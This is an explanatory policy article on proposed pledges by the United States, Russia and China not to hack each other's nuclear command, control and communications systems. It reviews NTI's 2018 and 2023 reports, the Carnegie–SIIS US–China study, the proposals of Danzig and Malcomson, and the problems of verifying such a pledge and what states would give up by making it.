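# Proposals to ban cyberattacks on nuclear command and control

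## What is nuclear command and control, and why did NTI warn about cyberattacks on it?

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs a way for its leaders to learn of an attack, decide on a response and get orders to its forces. The sensors, communication links, people and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Parts of NC3 run on computers, so a hacker might be able to interfere with it. Since 2014, American, Russian and Chinese experts have discussed a non-interference pledge, in which each state would promise not to carry out cyberattacks against the others' NC3 or, in some versions, not to enter those networks at all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that former US Senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded in 2001, argued for a rule of this kind in a 2018 report.

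### From detection to launch

The American system is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put it at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services added these piece by piece from the 1950s on, and Cortino and Murphy (2026) note in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that many people call the result a patchwork. It has to meet two competing demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority.

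Infrared satellites detect the intense heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile. A warning network combines the satellite and radar data, and officers assess whether North America is under attack. They look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, so that one faulty sensor is not enough for them to conclude that an attack is under way.

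If the evidence looks serious, the defense secretary and the country's top military officers describe the attack and the options to the president in an emergency conference. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service describes how the order then travels in a companion paper on launch authority. The president chooses a plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries, proves his identity with codes from a personal card, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that directs the nuclear forces. Strategic Command transmits it to the crews of the silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out. Aircraft can relay the order to submarines and replace command centers that an attack has destroyed. John R. Harvey adds a last function, enduring control of the surviving forces, which is needed to order them to stop.

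Computers are used in every one of these steps. They process what the satellites and radars detect, connect the leaders and pass targeting data to the missiles, according to Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes*. Much of the equipment is decades old, and the Pentagon is replacing it. The Congressional Budget Office expects that maintaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Cortino and Murphy worry that the new communications rely on internet-like networks that may not have been proven under attack. Russia's system is similar to the American one in age and size. China's is simpler and newer, while India and Pakistan concentrate command close to their political centers, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*.

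All of this would have to happen within minutes. A missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the evidence and decide. The pressure comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which an incoming strike could destroy in their silos. The United States therefore keeps the option of firing them on warning, before the enemy warheads land, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. Critics want to remove this option because a president who had acted on one of the Cold War's false alarms would have started a nuclear war. Its defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That answer is a good one for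 most glitches, but it is weaker against a deliberate deception, which would be designed to look unambiguous.

### Spying or preparing to attack

NTI uses "cyberattack" to mean any deliberate act that alters, disrupts, deceives, degrades or destroys a computer system or the information in it. Cyber espionage means entering a system to copy information without changing how the system works. "Intrusion" covers both. A defender who finds strange code in a military network may be unable to tell whether it is there for an attack or for espionage.

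Part of the reason is that serious attacks begin as reconnaissance. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of US–Chinese crises, explains that attackers usually need months inside a particular network before they can mount a powerful attack on it, and that this groundwork looks much like spying. An intruder who can copy files may also be able to wipe them. Some evidence suggests that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout, the first of two caused by hackers, began as espionage and later turned into an attack.

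Acton (2020) adds in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that analysts may need longer to work out what a piece of code can do than leaders have to make a decision. Even if analysts quickly show that the code can only be used for spying, the intruder could still send more harmful code through the same vulnerability. Assurances from the intruder would not help much either, since a state planning an attack would give the same ones.

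Entanglement, the sharing of satellites, radars, links or bases between nuclear and conventional forces, makes the uncertainty more dangerous. Saltini and colleagues note that most American NC3 systems serve both. According to Acton, Li and Zhao in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Russia uses its early-warning radars to track objects in space as well as missiles, and some Chinese missile bases command both nuclear and conventional brigades. Sharing saves money, and some governments may also hope that it will deter enemies from attacking the shared equipment.

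Suppose that the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and American technicians find unfamiliar code in a ground station that receives data from early-warning satellites. The station helps tell the president whether nuclear missiles are on their way, and it also alerts the defenses that shoot down conventional missiles in the region. China would have an ordinary military reason to interfere with those alerts, since its conventional missiles would get through more easily. But the technicians cannot tell why the code is there. It might be meant to copy data, to weaken the regional defenses, or to blind the United States ahead of a nuclear strike. It might also have spread by mistake from another military network.

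It might not be Chinese. Russia and North Korea also have motives to enter American nuclear networks, and in wartime officials tend to blame the country they are fighting. Acton gives an example from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. American officials found hackers in military networks and assumed that Iraq had sent them, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

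No one knows what the president would do about the ground station. The technicians could remove the code and wait, and the radars would still provide a separate check on any warning of attack. But the president might instead issue a nuclear threat, or order strikes on weapons that endanger the satellites. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of policy, kept open the option of a nuclear response to attacks on NC3, including cyberattacks. If the station were Chinese and the suspected intruder American, leaders in Beijing, who already worry that the United States might try to disarm them, might disperse their mobile nuclear missiles for protection. Washington could mistake this for preparation to fire. Analysts call this inadvertent escalation, in which one side's action leads to a step toward nuclear war that it did not intend.

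*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reviews studies based on real incidents, surveys and simulations that found little link between cyberattacks and escalation. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to change the course of a conflict. But no military crisis between great powers had occurred in the two decades before that review, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of code in an early-warning station during a war. The argument that such code could cause escalation rests on reasoning about incentives, which seems sound to me as far as it goes, but nobody has credibly estimated how likely escalation is.

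### The 2018 report

NTI convened its Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Study Group in 2016, with Nunn, former US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and the British politician Des Browne as co-chairs. The members included a retired general who had led Strategic Command, the political scientist Joseph Nye and Acton, so Acton's later work is not wholly independent of the group's. At the first of two meetings, in September 2016, members agreed that the threat deserved concern and began to identify the systems and attacks that mattered most. At the second, in June 2017, they worked through four scenarios. Two NTI officials then wrote the report, and members commented on the draft. Members did not necessarily agree with every point, so the report is best read as NTI's own argument, informed by the group.

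*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) builds that argument on a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a skilled and well-funded opponent, and that no technical fix could protect the Defense Department completely. It urged immediate action to ensure that the nuclear deterrent could survive such an attack. The board's finding covered military systems in general, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer apply it to nuclear ones. The Trump administration maintained in 2018 that NC3 "remains assured and effective." Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this can only be true of a given moment, and that planners should assume that intruders may already be inside.

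Their four scenarios run as follows.

- **False warning.** During a crisis with Russia, screens at the North American air defense command show many incoming missiles, and the president has minutes to decide whether the warning is real. The authors think a third party would be the most plausible culprit, since a state would more likely want to hide an attack than to fake one.
- **Cut communications.** Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of attack and try to reach their American counterparts, but the lines are down. In other versions, leaders lose touch with their own forces.
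- **Code in the supply chain.** An adversary slips malicious code into weapon components during manufacture. Its discovery in a crisis could shake confidence in the whole arsenal, and even a false but believable boast of having planted it could do so.
- **Cyber-assisted theft.** Security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear weapons, and weeks later a weapon turns out to be missing. The authors consider a forged launch order less credible than the other dangers.

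Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite real malfunctions to show that such things could happen. In 1980, American warning systems showed missiles heading for the United States, and staff traced the alarm to a faulty computer chip minutes before the president would have had to order retaliation. In 1983, the Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five incoming missiles. In 2010, a hardware failure cut communication with 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes.

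All three were faults, not attacks. They are good evidence that NC3 can produce false alarms and silences, and the 1980 case shows that trouble can start in the computers behind the sensors. They are much weaker evidence that an outsider could produce the same effects on purpose, because the outsider would have to get in. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that it is extremely hard to gain remote access to NC3 and covert control over it.

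In 2018, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. But press investigations cited by Klare had already reported an American operation to make North Korean missile tests fail. If those reports are right, the operation would be an exception, because NTI counts delivery systems among nuclear weapons systems, though it would have targeted missiles under test rather than the network that commands them.

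Two incidents reported in November 2026 are related to the subject, though neither is a disclosed attack on NC3. Hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, which holds missile-defense data from radar stations, among other data. The Air Force discovered the intrusion during a system upgrade, and it was unclear whether the hackers had looked at the data, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform* (Oliveira, 2026). The breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026). Hackers also reportedly sent fake nuclear warnings through public alert apps (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Send Fake Nuclear Threat Alerts to Ukrainian and Russian Citizens*), but those apps warn civilians and are not part of military early warning. The public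 record is limited evidence of whether NC3 has been attacked, because planted code is useful only while it stays hidden and a government that finds some has reasons to keep quiet.

### Where the norm fits

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer make nine recommendations in four groups.

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of launch through miscalculation | Develop options for longer decision time; establish norms against the use of cyber weapons on nuclear weapons systems; make nuclear forces and NC3 more resilient |
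| Reduce risks to the deterrent | Secure and diversify critical systems; give priority to cyber risks in modernization plans; keep a body of trained experts |
| Reduce the risk of unauthorized use | Strengthen the security of weapons and review their exposure to combined physical and cyber attacks |
| Take a global approach | Open a dialogue with Russia; increase international cooperation |

The norm would be a shared expectation about how states behave, without the force of a treaty. It was proposed alongside longer decision time and greater resilience, which do not depend on anyone else's good behavior. Longer decision time would help whether a false warning came from Russia, a terrorist group or a faulty chip, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that it may be the only way to compensate for the cyber threat. Resilience would keep leaders in touch with their forces and foreign counterparts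 after a successful attack. A norm would give states a reason not to intrude in the first place. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concede that it would be difficult to verify, but argue that it could still help states judge who was behind an attack.

The study group debated whether a president told of an incoming attack should be able to order a response that would go ahead only after a set delay, perhaps ten hours. Supporters said this would leave time to cancel if the warning proved false. Others feared that it would make a president more willing to give the order, that a cancellation might fail, or that news of the order might leak and provoke the attack it was meant to answer. The group did not settle the matter, and NTI called for more study.

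Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer discuss the norm in less detail. They return to it in their advice on talks with Russia and on wider cooperation, but their wording varies. They propose restricting the use of cyber weapons in one place, limiting "state cyber activity" against nuclear weapons systems in another, and having states refrain from cyberattacks in a third. A ban on attacks would still allow espionage, but a limit on all cyber activity would require intelligence agencies to give up a source of information about the weapons they most want to watch.

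## What would the United States, Russia and China promise each other?

Danzig (2014), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, suggested a pledge four years before NTI's 2018 report. Richard Danzig, who had been Navy secretary under President Clinton, wrote the study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It was mainly about how the United States could cope with insecure computer systems. The United States, Russia and China had apparently never used hacking to attack one another physically, and Danzig wanted Washington to build on this restraint by renouncing cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. According to Marks (2014), in *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China*, he also wanted the three governments to agree not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command and control.

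His reasoning came from deterrence theory. Two nuclear-armed states have little reason to attack each other as long as each is sure that the other could retaliate, which strategists call mutually assured destruction, or MAD. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* describes the worry that a state might disable its rival's nuclear systems by hacking and then believe it could strike safely. In slides for a later talk, Danzig (2015) argued that the United States and China should each want the other to have an assured "second strike", meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, because a country that doubted this ability might panic and fire first. Both would therefore gain by staying out of the computer systems that the other's arsenal depends on. Otherwise they would move from MAD to MUD, which the security firm Langner spells out as mutually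 unassured destruction.

"Staying out" of these systems is a stronger promise than not attacking them, because it also rules out entering them to copy files. Danzig's two wordings therefore differ on espionage, much as NTI's did in 2018.

In January 2018, Scott Malcomson of New America, another Washington think tank, argued for a three-way deal in *Trump could push us into arms negotiations*. United Nations talks on rules for cyberspace had collapsed the summer before. They had sought common ground among states large and small, and had put off dealing with the rivalry among the strongest. Malcomson wanted to begin with the strongest. The United States, Russia and China were all expanding arsenals that depended on electronic networks, and each needed confidence in its rivals' control over their weapons as well as in its own. All three would also like to keep lesser powers out of their systems.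 He thought these interests pointed toward a "cyber non-aggression agreement" on strategic nuclear systems. The three might even share intelligence about threats, because one could mistake an outsider's attack for the work of another.

Malcomson admitted that such a pact would leave states outside it relatively more vulnerable, and he called the status quo it would preserve highly questionable. He did not define aggression, so it is unclear whether spying would count. His op-ed is best read as a case for talks. He also assumed that each of the three countries wants the others' nuclear forces to be secure. But when American and Chinese experts discussed this in detail, the Americans were not willing to go that far.

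### The American and Chinese paper

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint project on the subject in 2017. The experts they consulted included a retired general who had been deputy head of US Cyber Command and professors at the Chinese military's National Defense University. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) sets out a range of options without settling on one text.

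The most ambitious option is a formal commitment not to enter each other's "core NC3" by cyber means. Each government could go on collecting information about the other's nuclear forces in other ways. The difficulty is that neither can respect a boundary without knowing where it is, and both keep the details of these systems secret. Perkovich and colleagues offer three ways around this, from the most demanding to the least:

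- The two sides agree on a general description of what is off limits. It could include command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, weapons and delivery systems, the links between them, and essential support such as power supplies.
- Each side gives the other a list of the systems it wants to protect. If a state leaves something off its list, the other side might enter it inadvertently without breaking the promise.
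- Neither side describes its systems in advance. A state that finds an intruder in a core system notifies the government it suspects, which has to withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation. If that government was not responsible, it could help to find out who was.

Any of these promises could be limited to peacetime. Notification after the fact requires the least disclosure beforehand, but the state that complains has to admit that someone got into its nuclear network and reveal that it can detect the intrusion. It also has to identify the intruder correctly.

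Perkovich and colleagues add narrower commitments. Each government could require its most senior leaders to approve any cyber operation against the other's NC3. The two could agree not to target satellites that matter for nuclear command, without having to say whether each satellite serves nuclear purposes, conventional purposes or both. They could also promise to control hackers who act under their direction, operate from their territory or use government-developed tools.

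The Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise not to intrude, which they expected to reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and keep its weapons at higher readiness. They also suggested that China would not be inclined to intrude anyway, because they doubted that it could mount an effective attack on American NC3. If they were right, China would have given up little by making the promise.

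Most of the Americans thought the promise unwise or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, and they did not want to give up a means of limiting China's ability to escalate with conventional or nuclear missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word. They proposed instead that the United States secretly study how its own operations against Chinese NC3 might go wrong, and run exercises to find the most dangerous cases. The Americans did see a shared interest in controlling third-party hackers, but the Chinese doubted that any commitment was feasible in the political climate of the time.

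### NTI's six recommendations

NTI took its 2018 findings to Moscow in 2019 and then held online meetings in 2020 and 2021 with American, British and Russian experts from outside government. The Russians included a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) came out of those meetings, a year and a half into the full-scale war in Ukraine. It recommends that the United States and Russia:

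1. Refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons and related systems, including NC3, delivery systems and early warning.
2. Look for ways to reduce entanglement, for example by isolating nuclear systems from satellite navigation networks and civilian infrastructure.
3. Keep improving the cybersecurity of their own nuclear systems, partly through fail-safe reviews, in which each state examines its own systems for weaknesses.
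4. Share more information and communicate more in tense periods. They should use the existing cyber hotline within hours of a suspected incident, give notice of cyber exercises and pool data on missile launches.
5. Require the officials who can order nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent.
6. Stop threatening a nuclear response to cyberattacks.

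The first recommendation is the pledge itself, which is the broadest discussed here. A footnote defines interference to include espionage as well as attack. The pledge also covers the companies that supply parts and the plants that make warheads, and NTI asks for a public commitment that includes systems shared with conventional forces. Neither government should help anyone else interfere with the nuclear systems of a country that complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That wording does not clearly protect India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

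The text is less consistent about timing. The main recommendation covers peacetime and periods of tension, and rules out intrusions for intelligence purposes in both. But under the step meant to implement it, the two countries would give up digital spying on NC3 "during peacetime." Neither passage mentions war.

Some of the other recommendations would matter even if the pledge failed. The fifth would have a president, rather than a cyber commander, decide whether to run the risk. The sixth has what NTI calls "a potentially important exception," under which a state might keep the option of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack that severely damages its NC3, the systems that the pledge is meant to protect.

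The fourth has been tried before, without success. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes over taxes, legal liability and American missile defense held it up, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. NTI suggests a virtual center instead, which could start with information that is already public and might later include China.

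NTI records no disagreement between the Russians and the Americans. This is weak evidence that they agreed, because NTI also says that taking part did not imply support for every point. The Carnegie paper is more useful here because it shows which side objected to what.

| | Danzig, as reported by Marks (2014) | Malcomson (2018) | Perkovich and colleagues (2021) | NTI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
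| Parties | US, Russia, China | US, Russia, China | US, China | US, Russia |
| Systems | Nuclear command and control | Strategic nuclear systems | Core NC3, with several ways to define it | Nuclear weapons, NC3, delivery, early warning, suppliers |
| Ban on espionage? | No, attacks only | Unclear | Yes, inside core NC3 | Yes |
| Shared nuclear and conventional systems? | No mention | No mention | Depends on the option | Yes |
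| Form | Agreement among the three | Negotiated agreement | Formal commitment, or parallel restraint | Public political commitment, which one state could make alone |
| Checks | No mention | None, though perhaps shared threat intelligence | Notification of intrusions; very hard to verify | Hotline and data sharing; strict verification may be impossible |

### One implant under two promises

Suppose technicians find a program in a computer that processes early-warning data. The program copies files and sends them abroad but does not change how the computer works. The state that planted it would have kept a promise of "no cyberattack on NC3", because copying alone is not an attack in NTI's sense. But it would have broken a promise of "no cyber interference in nuclear weapons and related systems", as NTI used the word "interference" in 2023.

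This result depends on the footnote. In ordinary English, copying a document without changing it does not obviously interfere with it, so a government that wanted to keep spying could sign the second promise on that reading. Acton also uses "cyber interference" to cover both espionage and attack, but a negotiated text would have to state that definition explicitly.

NTI's version also covers "related systems," so it would forbid the program even in the network of a company that makes missile parts. That network is outside NC3 and, on most readings, outside the "core NC3" of the Carnegie paper.

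Technicians cannot tell whether the program breaks the narrow promise until they know what it can do. The broad promise avoids this problem because the program's presence alone breaks it. But every spy program that anyone discovers would then count as a broken nuclear promise, which could happen often among countries that spy on each other as much as these do.

The broad promise would also require governments to give up intelligence, and the two expert groups disagree about how useful that intelligence is. NTI says in a footnote that information from such spying would probably not be decisive and so is of limited use, but gives no argument for this view. Perkovich and colleagues call it highly valuable, because it could show that an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike, or reassure a worried government that no strike is coming. Their account seems more plausible, and it helps explain why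 intelligence agencies would resist a ban even if they had no wish to attack anything.

### How China's position differs from Russia's

The United States and Russia together own roughly 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The United States bases its policy toward Russia on the premise that each country is vulnerable to the other, and the two have talked for decades about how to keep that relationship stable. The United States has never accepted the same premise about China. China's arsenal was far smaller when the Carnegie paper appeared, and most of it was on land. Chinese experts fear that the United States could destroy or disable much of it in a first strike and use missile defenses against whatever was left.

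Russia has similar worries. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (2016) described Russia as acutely concerned about cyber interference, but described China's limited arsenal as particularly easy to disable. The gap between the two arsenals has since narrowed, and FAS's *On the Precipice* (2026) refers to China's rise to nuclear "near peer" status.

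A pledge would therefore mean more to Beijing, but it would also require Washington to give up something that a pledge to Moscow might not. The United States has promised to defend allies in Asia, who worry that it would hesitate if China could destroy American cities in return. According to Perkovich and colleagues, if the United States felt forced to attack China's retaliatory forces, it would probably begin with cyber and conventional weapons. The American experts did not want to rule this out. Danzig's argument leads to the opposite conclusion, that everyone is safer if China is sure it can retaliate.

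Researchers have not settled which view is right. Schneider (2026) finds the literature on cyberspace and nuclear stability full of contradictory assumptions, including about whether uncertainty over weaknesses in NC3 encourages a state to strike first or makes it more cautious. The American objection is strongest for a war already under way, so it is a weaker reason to refuse a promise limited to peacetime. However, a peacetime ban would also forbid the preparation that a wartime cyberattack requires.

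Entanglement makes the problem harder with China. China's conventional and nuclear missiles may share one command system. If they do, a promise to stay out of China's NC3 would also keep the United States out of the network that directs conventional missiles at American forces in a regional war. The United States is moving in the same direction by linking sensors and communications across all its armed services in a system that defense officials have said will be intertwined with NC3. In the Russian case, NTI proposes separating nuclear systems from conventional ones where possible, though it concedes that full separation would be expensive.

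The two relationships also differ in how much each side is willing to disclose. The United States acknowledges that it has offensive cyber forces and publishes some of its doctrine. China declines to discuss its offensive capabilities, and has traditionally regarded secrecy about its forces as a way to offset American advantages. This makes the Carnegie option of exchanging lists awkward for Beijing, since a list of the most important parts of a small nuclear force would also help someone plan an attack on it. In the talks, American experts wanted China to admit to having offensive capabilities before the two sides discussed restraint, while China wanted the United States to acknowledge that its cyber strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Chinese officials tend to believe that trust has to come before concrete agreements, whereas American officials tend to believe that concrete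 steps build trust.

### Changes since 2025

NTI (2025) examined how AI and other commercial technologies could affect nuclear security. It recommended that Congress create a national commission on innovation in this field, and that nuclear modernization prioritize new designs over like-for-like replacements of Cold War systems. The United States could carry out both recommendations alone, along with several that NTI made in 2023.

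Both the Carnegie paper and NTI's 2023 report relied on New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It expired in February 2026. The United States now wants arms control talks with both Russia and China, the same three countries Danzig and Malcomson wanted to bring together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). But the day after New START expired, China repeated that it did not plan to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage," and Russia suggested including Britain and France, SpaceWar reported. Russia and China did make a general pledge in 2015 not to carry out cyberattacks on each other, as The Nation's *Time to Pursue an International Cyber Treaty?* notes.

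## Can such a pledge be verified, and is it worth making if it cannot?

In 2018, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that states could pledge not to attack the communication systems behind each other's nuclear forces, but that an agreement would be hard to reach and "essentially impossible to verify" because many of those systems also serve conventional forces. A pledge limited to purely nuclear networks would face most of the same problems.

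### Why nobody can check

Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count. Silos are visible from space, and under New START American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count the warheads on individual missiles. Code has no physical size or fixed location, and a state can copy it for free and keep it on any computer. War on the Rocks therefore concludes that limits in cyberspace would have to cover behavior, since "bean counting" is not possible.

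Inspections would also give away secrets. If inspectors visited the other side's hacking units, they would see tools that work only as long as the target does not know about them. If they searched a nuclear network for intruders, they would learn how the network is built and where it is weak. Physical inspections can avoid this problem. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) proposes visits to empty warhead stores, where the host could cover anything sensitive. Inspectors would then use radiation detectors to confirm that nothing under the covers was nuclear. Software gives off no radiation, so inspectors could not check for it this way. The Trump administration is now pressing for reciprocal nuclear site visits with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Each side could learn something about the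 other's weapons from such visits, but not whether the other had planted code in its networks.

The evidence of a broken pledge would be in the victim's own computers, so a state could search for it without anyone's permission. Inspecting another state's missiles usually requires that state's consent. But a search that finds nothing may mean either that there is no intruder or that the intruder is well hidden. In the extreme case, Acton writes, a state might discover an attack only when it tried to launch its weapons and could not.

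If the search does turn something up, investigators still have to work out who put it there. Their findings usually become more accurate with time, but in a crisis leaders may have to act before the investigators finish. Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who wrote the Nautilus Institute paper, is less worried about this because so few actors could get into NC3 and degrade it that the list of suspects would be short. That is a fair point, but a short list that includes both Russia and China is not much help to a president in a confrontation with one of them.

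A pledge that banned only attacks would leave investigators with the further problem of telling attack from espionage, which begin in the same way.

### A promise without inspectors

Lindsay thinks these problems are fatal. Cyber operations rely on deception, so an agreement to limit them requires states to promise not to lie, and such a promise is good cover for lying.

Acton accepts that a ban on cyber operations against nuclear forces could not be verified in the traditional sense, but thinks it might still be enforceable. A state tempted to cheat would know that the other side was probably scanning its networks continuously, might find the intrusion and could respond in kind. However, the victim would first have to know whom to punish. Responding in kind would also mean entering the cheater's nuclear network, which the pledge is supposed to prevent. The victim could instead impose sanctions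 or publish what it had found, but those penalties seem small next to what a state might hope to gain by disrupting an enemy's arsenal.

Some evidence suggests that unverified promises can change how states behave in cyberspace. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would use hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement and aimed mostly at defense contractors and at IT and communications firms. Acton infers that China largely, though not completely, stopped hacking for commercial gain. This evidence covers only three years and a different kind of target. Commercial theft affects many companies, so analysts can notice when it declines. Intrusions into NC3 would be rare, so analysts who found none could not tell whether the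 intrusions had stopped or gone undetected.

Acton and colleagues propose that the United States and China exchange figures on their stocks of nuclear material. Neither could fully check the other's figures. They say each country would have to decide whether it was better off with the information than without it. A non-interference pledge can be judged the same way. A promise from Beijing would not allow Washington to relax its defenses, but Washington might face fewer intrusions, since Chinese officials would have to break their leader's word to carry one out. Whether the pledge is worth having depends on what Washington would give up in return.

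### What states would give up

Some of a pledge's drawbacks come from systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces. A state that promises not to attack them gives up targets it might want in a conventional war, but a pledge that excludes them leaves out many of the systems where a mistake is most likely. Supporters reply that states could separate their nuclear and conventional systems or declare which ones are off limits.

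States would lose more from a ban on espionage, because spying inside NC3 can give warning of a nuclear strike. Satellites in low orbit pass over a given place only briefly, whereas an intruder inside a command network might be able to watch an adversary's forces continuously. But Acton explains that discovering such an intruder would be unusually alarming. A country generally does not know whether camouflage has hidden its missiles, but if it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that its defenses have failed and may fear that the intruder has already learned where the missiles are. States have other ways to watch for an attack, including imagery and intercepted signals, that do not cause the same fear. The case for giving up digital spying is therefore strongest where these other sources are good, which only the intelligence agencies can judge.

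States that plan to limit the damage they would suffer in a nuclear war have a further reason to refuse the pledge. They would try to destroy enemy weapons before launch and shoot down the rest, and disrupting the enemy's communications would help with both. Lindsay's Cold War example is Canopy Wing, an American program meant to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and according to one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines." Acton doubts that a cyberattack could do more than delay an enemy's launch, because nuclear states have several communication systems and could find cruder ways to give orders. Even a delay would help a state trying to destroy missiles on the ground.

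Lindsay mainly argues that this option endangers the state that holds it. A country can show off a missile to make an enemy back down, but it cannot reveal that it has compromised the enemy's command network, because the enemy would then repair the network. So in a crisis the attacker believes it has an advantage that the target knows nothing about. Both may stand firm, each expecting the other to back down, and clear-thinking leaders could end up in a war that neither would have chosen if both had had the same information. He considers this the most dangerous of the 21 routes to escalation he lists, though he stresses that all are very unlikely.

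*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports on a war game with 580 players. Players who were confident that they could hack the enemy attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than players' fear about weaknesses in their own systems, which did not give them an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players do not face real consequences, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it does weaken the case for keeping the option of cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, because a state that keeps it may overestimate what it can do.

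Governments may still be unwilling to renounce such attacks completely. Kier, Rand and Thies (2022), in *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, imagine a state that is certain a nuclear attack is coming and could use cyber means to help prevent it. They find it hard to believe that the state would hold back, so they do not propose a total ban.

For the same reason, states would gain most from cheating in a crisis. In quiet years an intrusion yields intelligence, but once leaders expect nuclear war, it might save cities. Supporters can answer that an attack on NC3 takes long preparation, so states that kept the pledge in peacetime would have little in place to use later. But cheating is hardest to detect at that early stage. A pledge therefore seems more likely to stop intrusions that a government values little than to stop a government seriously preparing for nuclear war. Stopping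 low-value intrusions is still worthwhile, because they could cause just as much alarm if discovered at the wrong moment.

### Would a pledge point to another culprit?

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also suggest that a pledge nobody can verify might keep states from retaliating against each other by mistake. Once states had agreed not to attack nuclear systems, they could more readily assume that an attack was the work of a nonstate group.

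The argument works only if the pledge changes what states do. Suppose, for illustration, that without a pledge a country's nuclear networks would suffer 100 intrusions over some period, 80 by its main rival and 20 by everyone else.

| Invented case | Rival's intrusions | Others' intrusions | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Pledge cuts the rival's intrusions by three quarters | 20 | 20 | 50% |
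| Rival ignores the pledge | 80 | 20 | 80% |

If the pledge works, officials who find an intruder have good reason to be less sure that it is the rival. But that doubt is a mistake if the rival is ignoring the pledge, and it helps the rival avoid blame.

Officials would not know which of these cases they were in. If they thought the two were equally likely, they should expect an average of 50 intrusions by the rival and 20 by others, which puts the rival's share at about 71 percent. This is closer to 80 than to 50 because a rival that cheats is responsible for more of the intrusions that officials could find. The pledge would therefore lower their estimate by only nine points, which is hardly enough to change a president's mind. It would do more if officials had independent reasons to believe that the rival was complying, but those reasons would normally come from verification.

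Lindsay thinks that nonstate groups probably couldn't do much against NC3 and that the likeliest intruders are other nuclear powers, which could fall back on their own weapons if the operation went wrong. If he is right, the alternative to blaming Russia will usually be blaming China or North Korea, and a pledge between Washington and Moscow would make that more likely. The pledge could prevent a mistaken war with Russia, but the incident could still do harm.

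### What earlier promises can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union made a related commitment in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each country must maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not ban interference, but its wording is broad enough to cover hacking, and it has no end date.

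A duty to report avoids much of the verification problem, because the country that suffers the interference is the one that must report it. But that country may prefer to stay silent rather than tell a possible culprit what it has found. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to notify each other of serious cyber incidents, but Kier and colleagues write that cooperation stopped during the Crimea crisis a year later. An unexplained intrusion would be most dangerous when relations break down, so a channel that closes at that point is of limited use.

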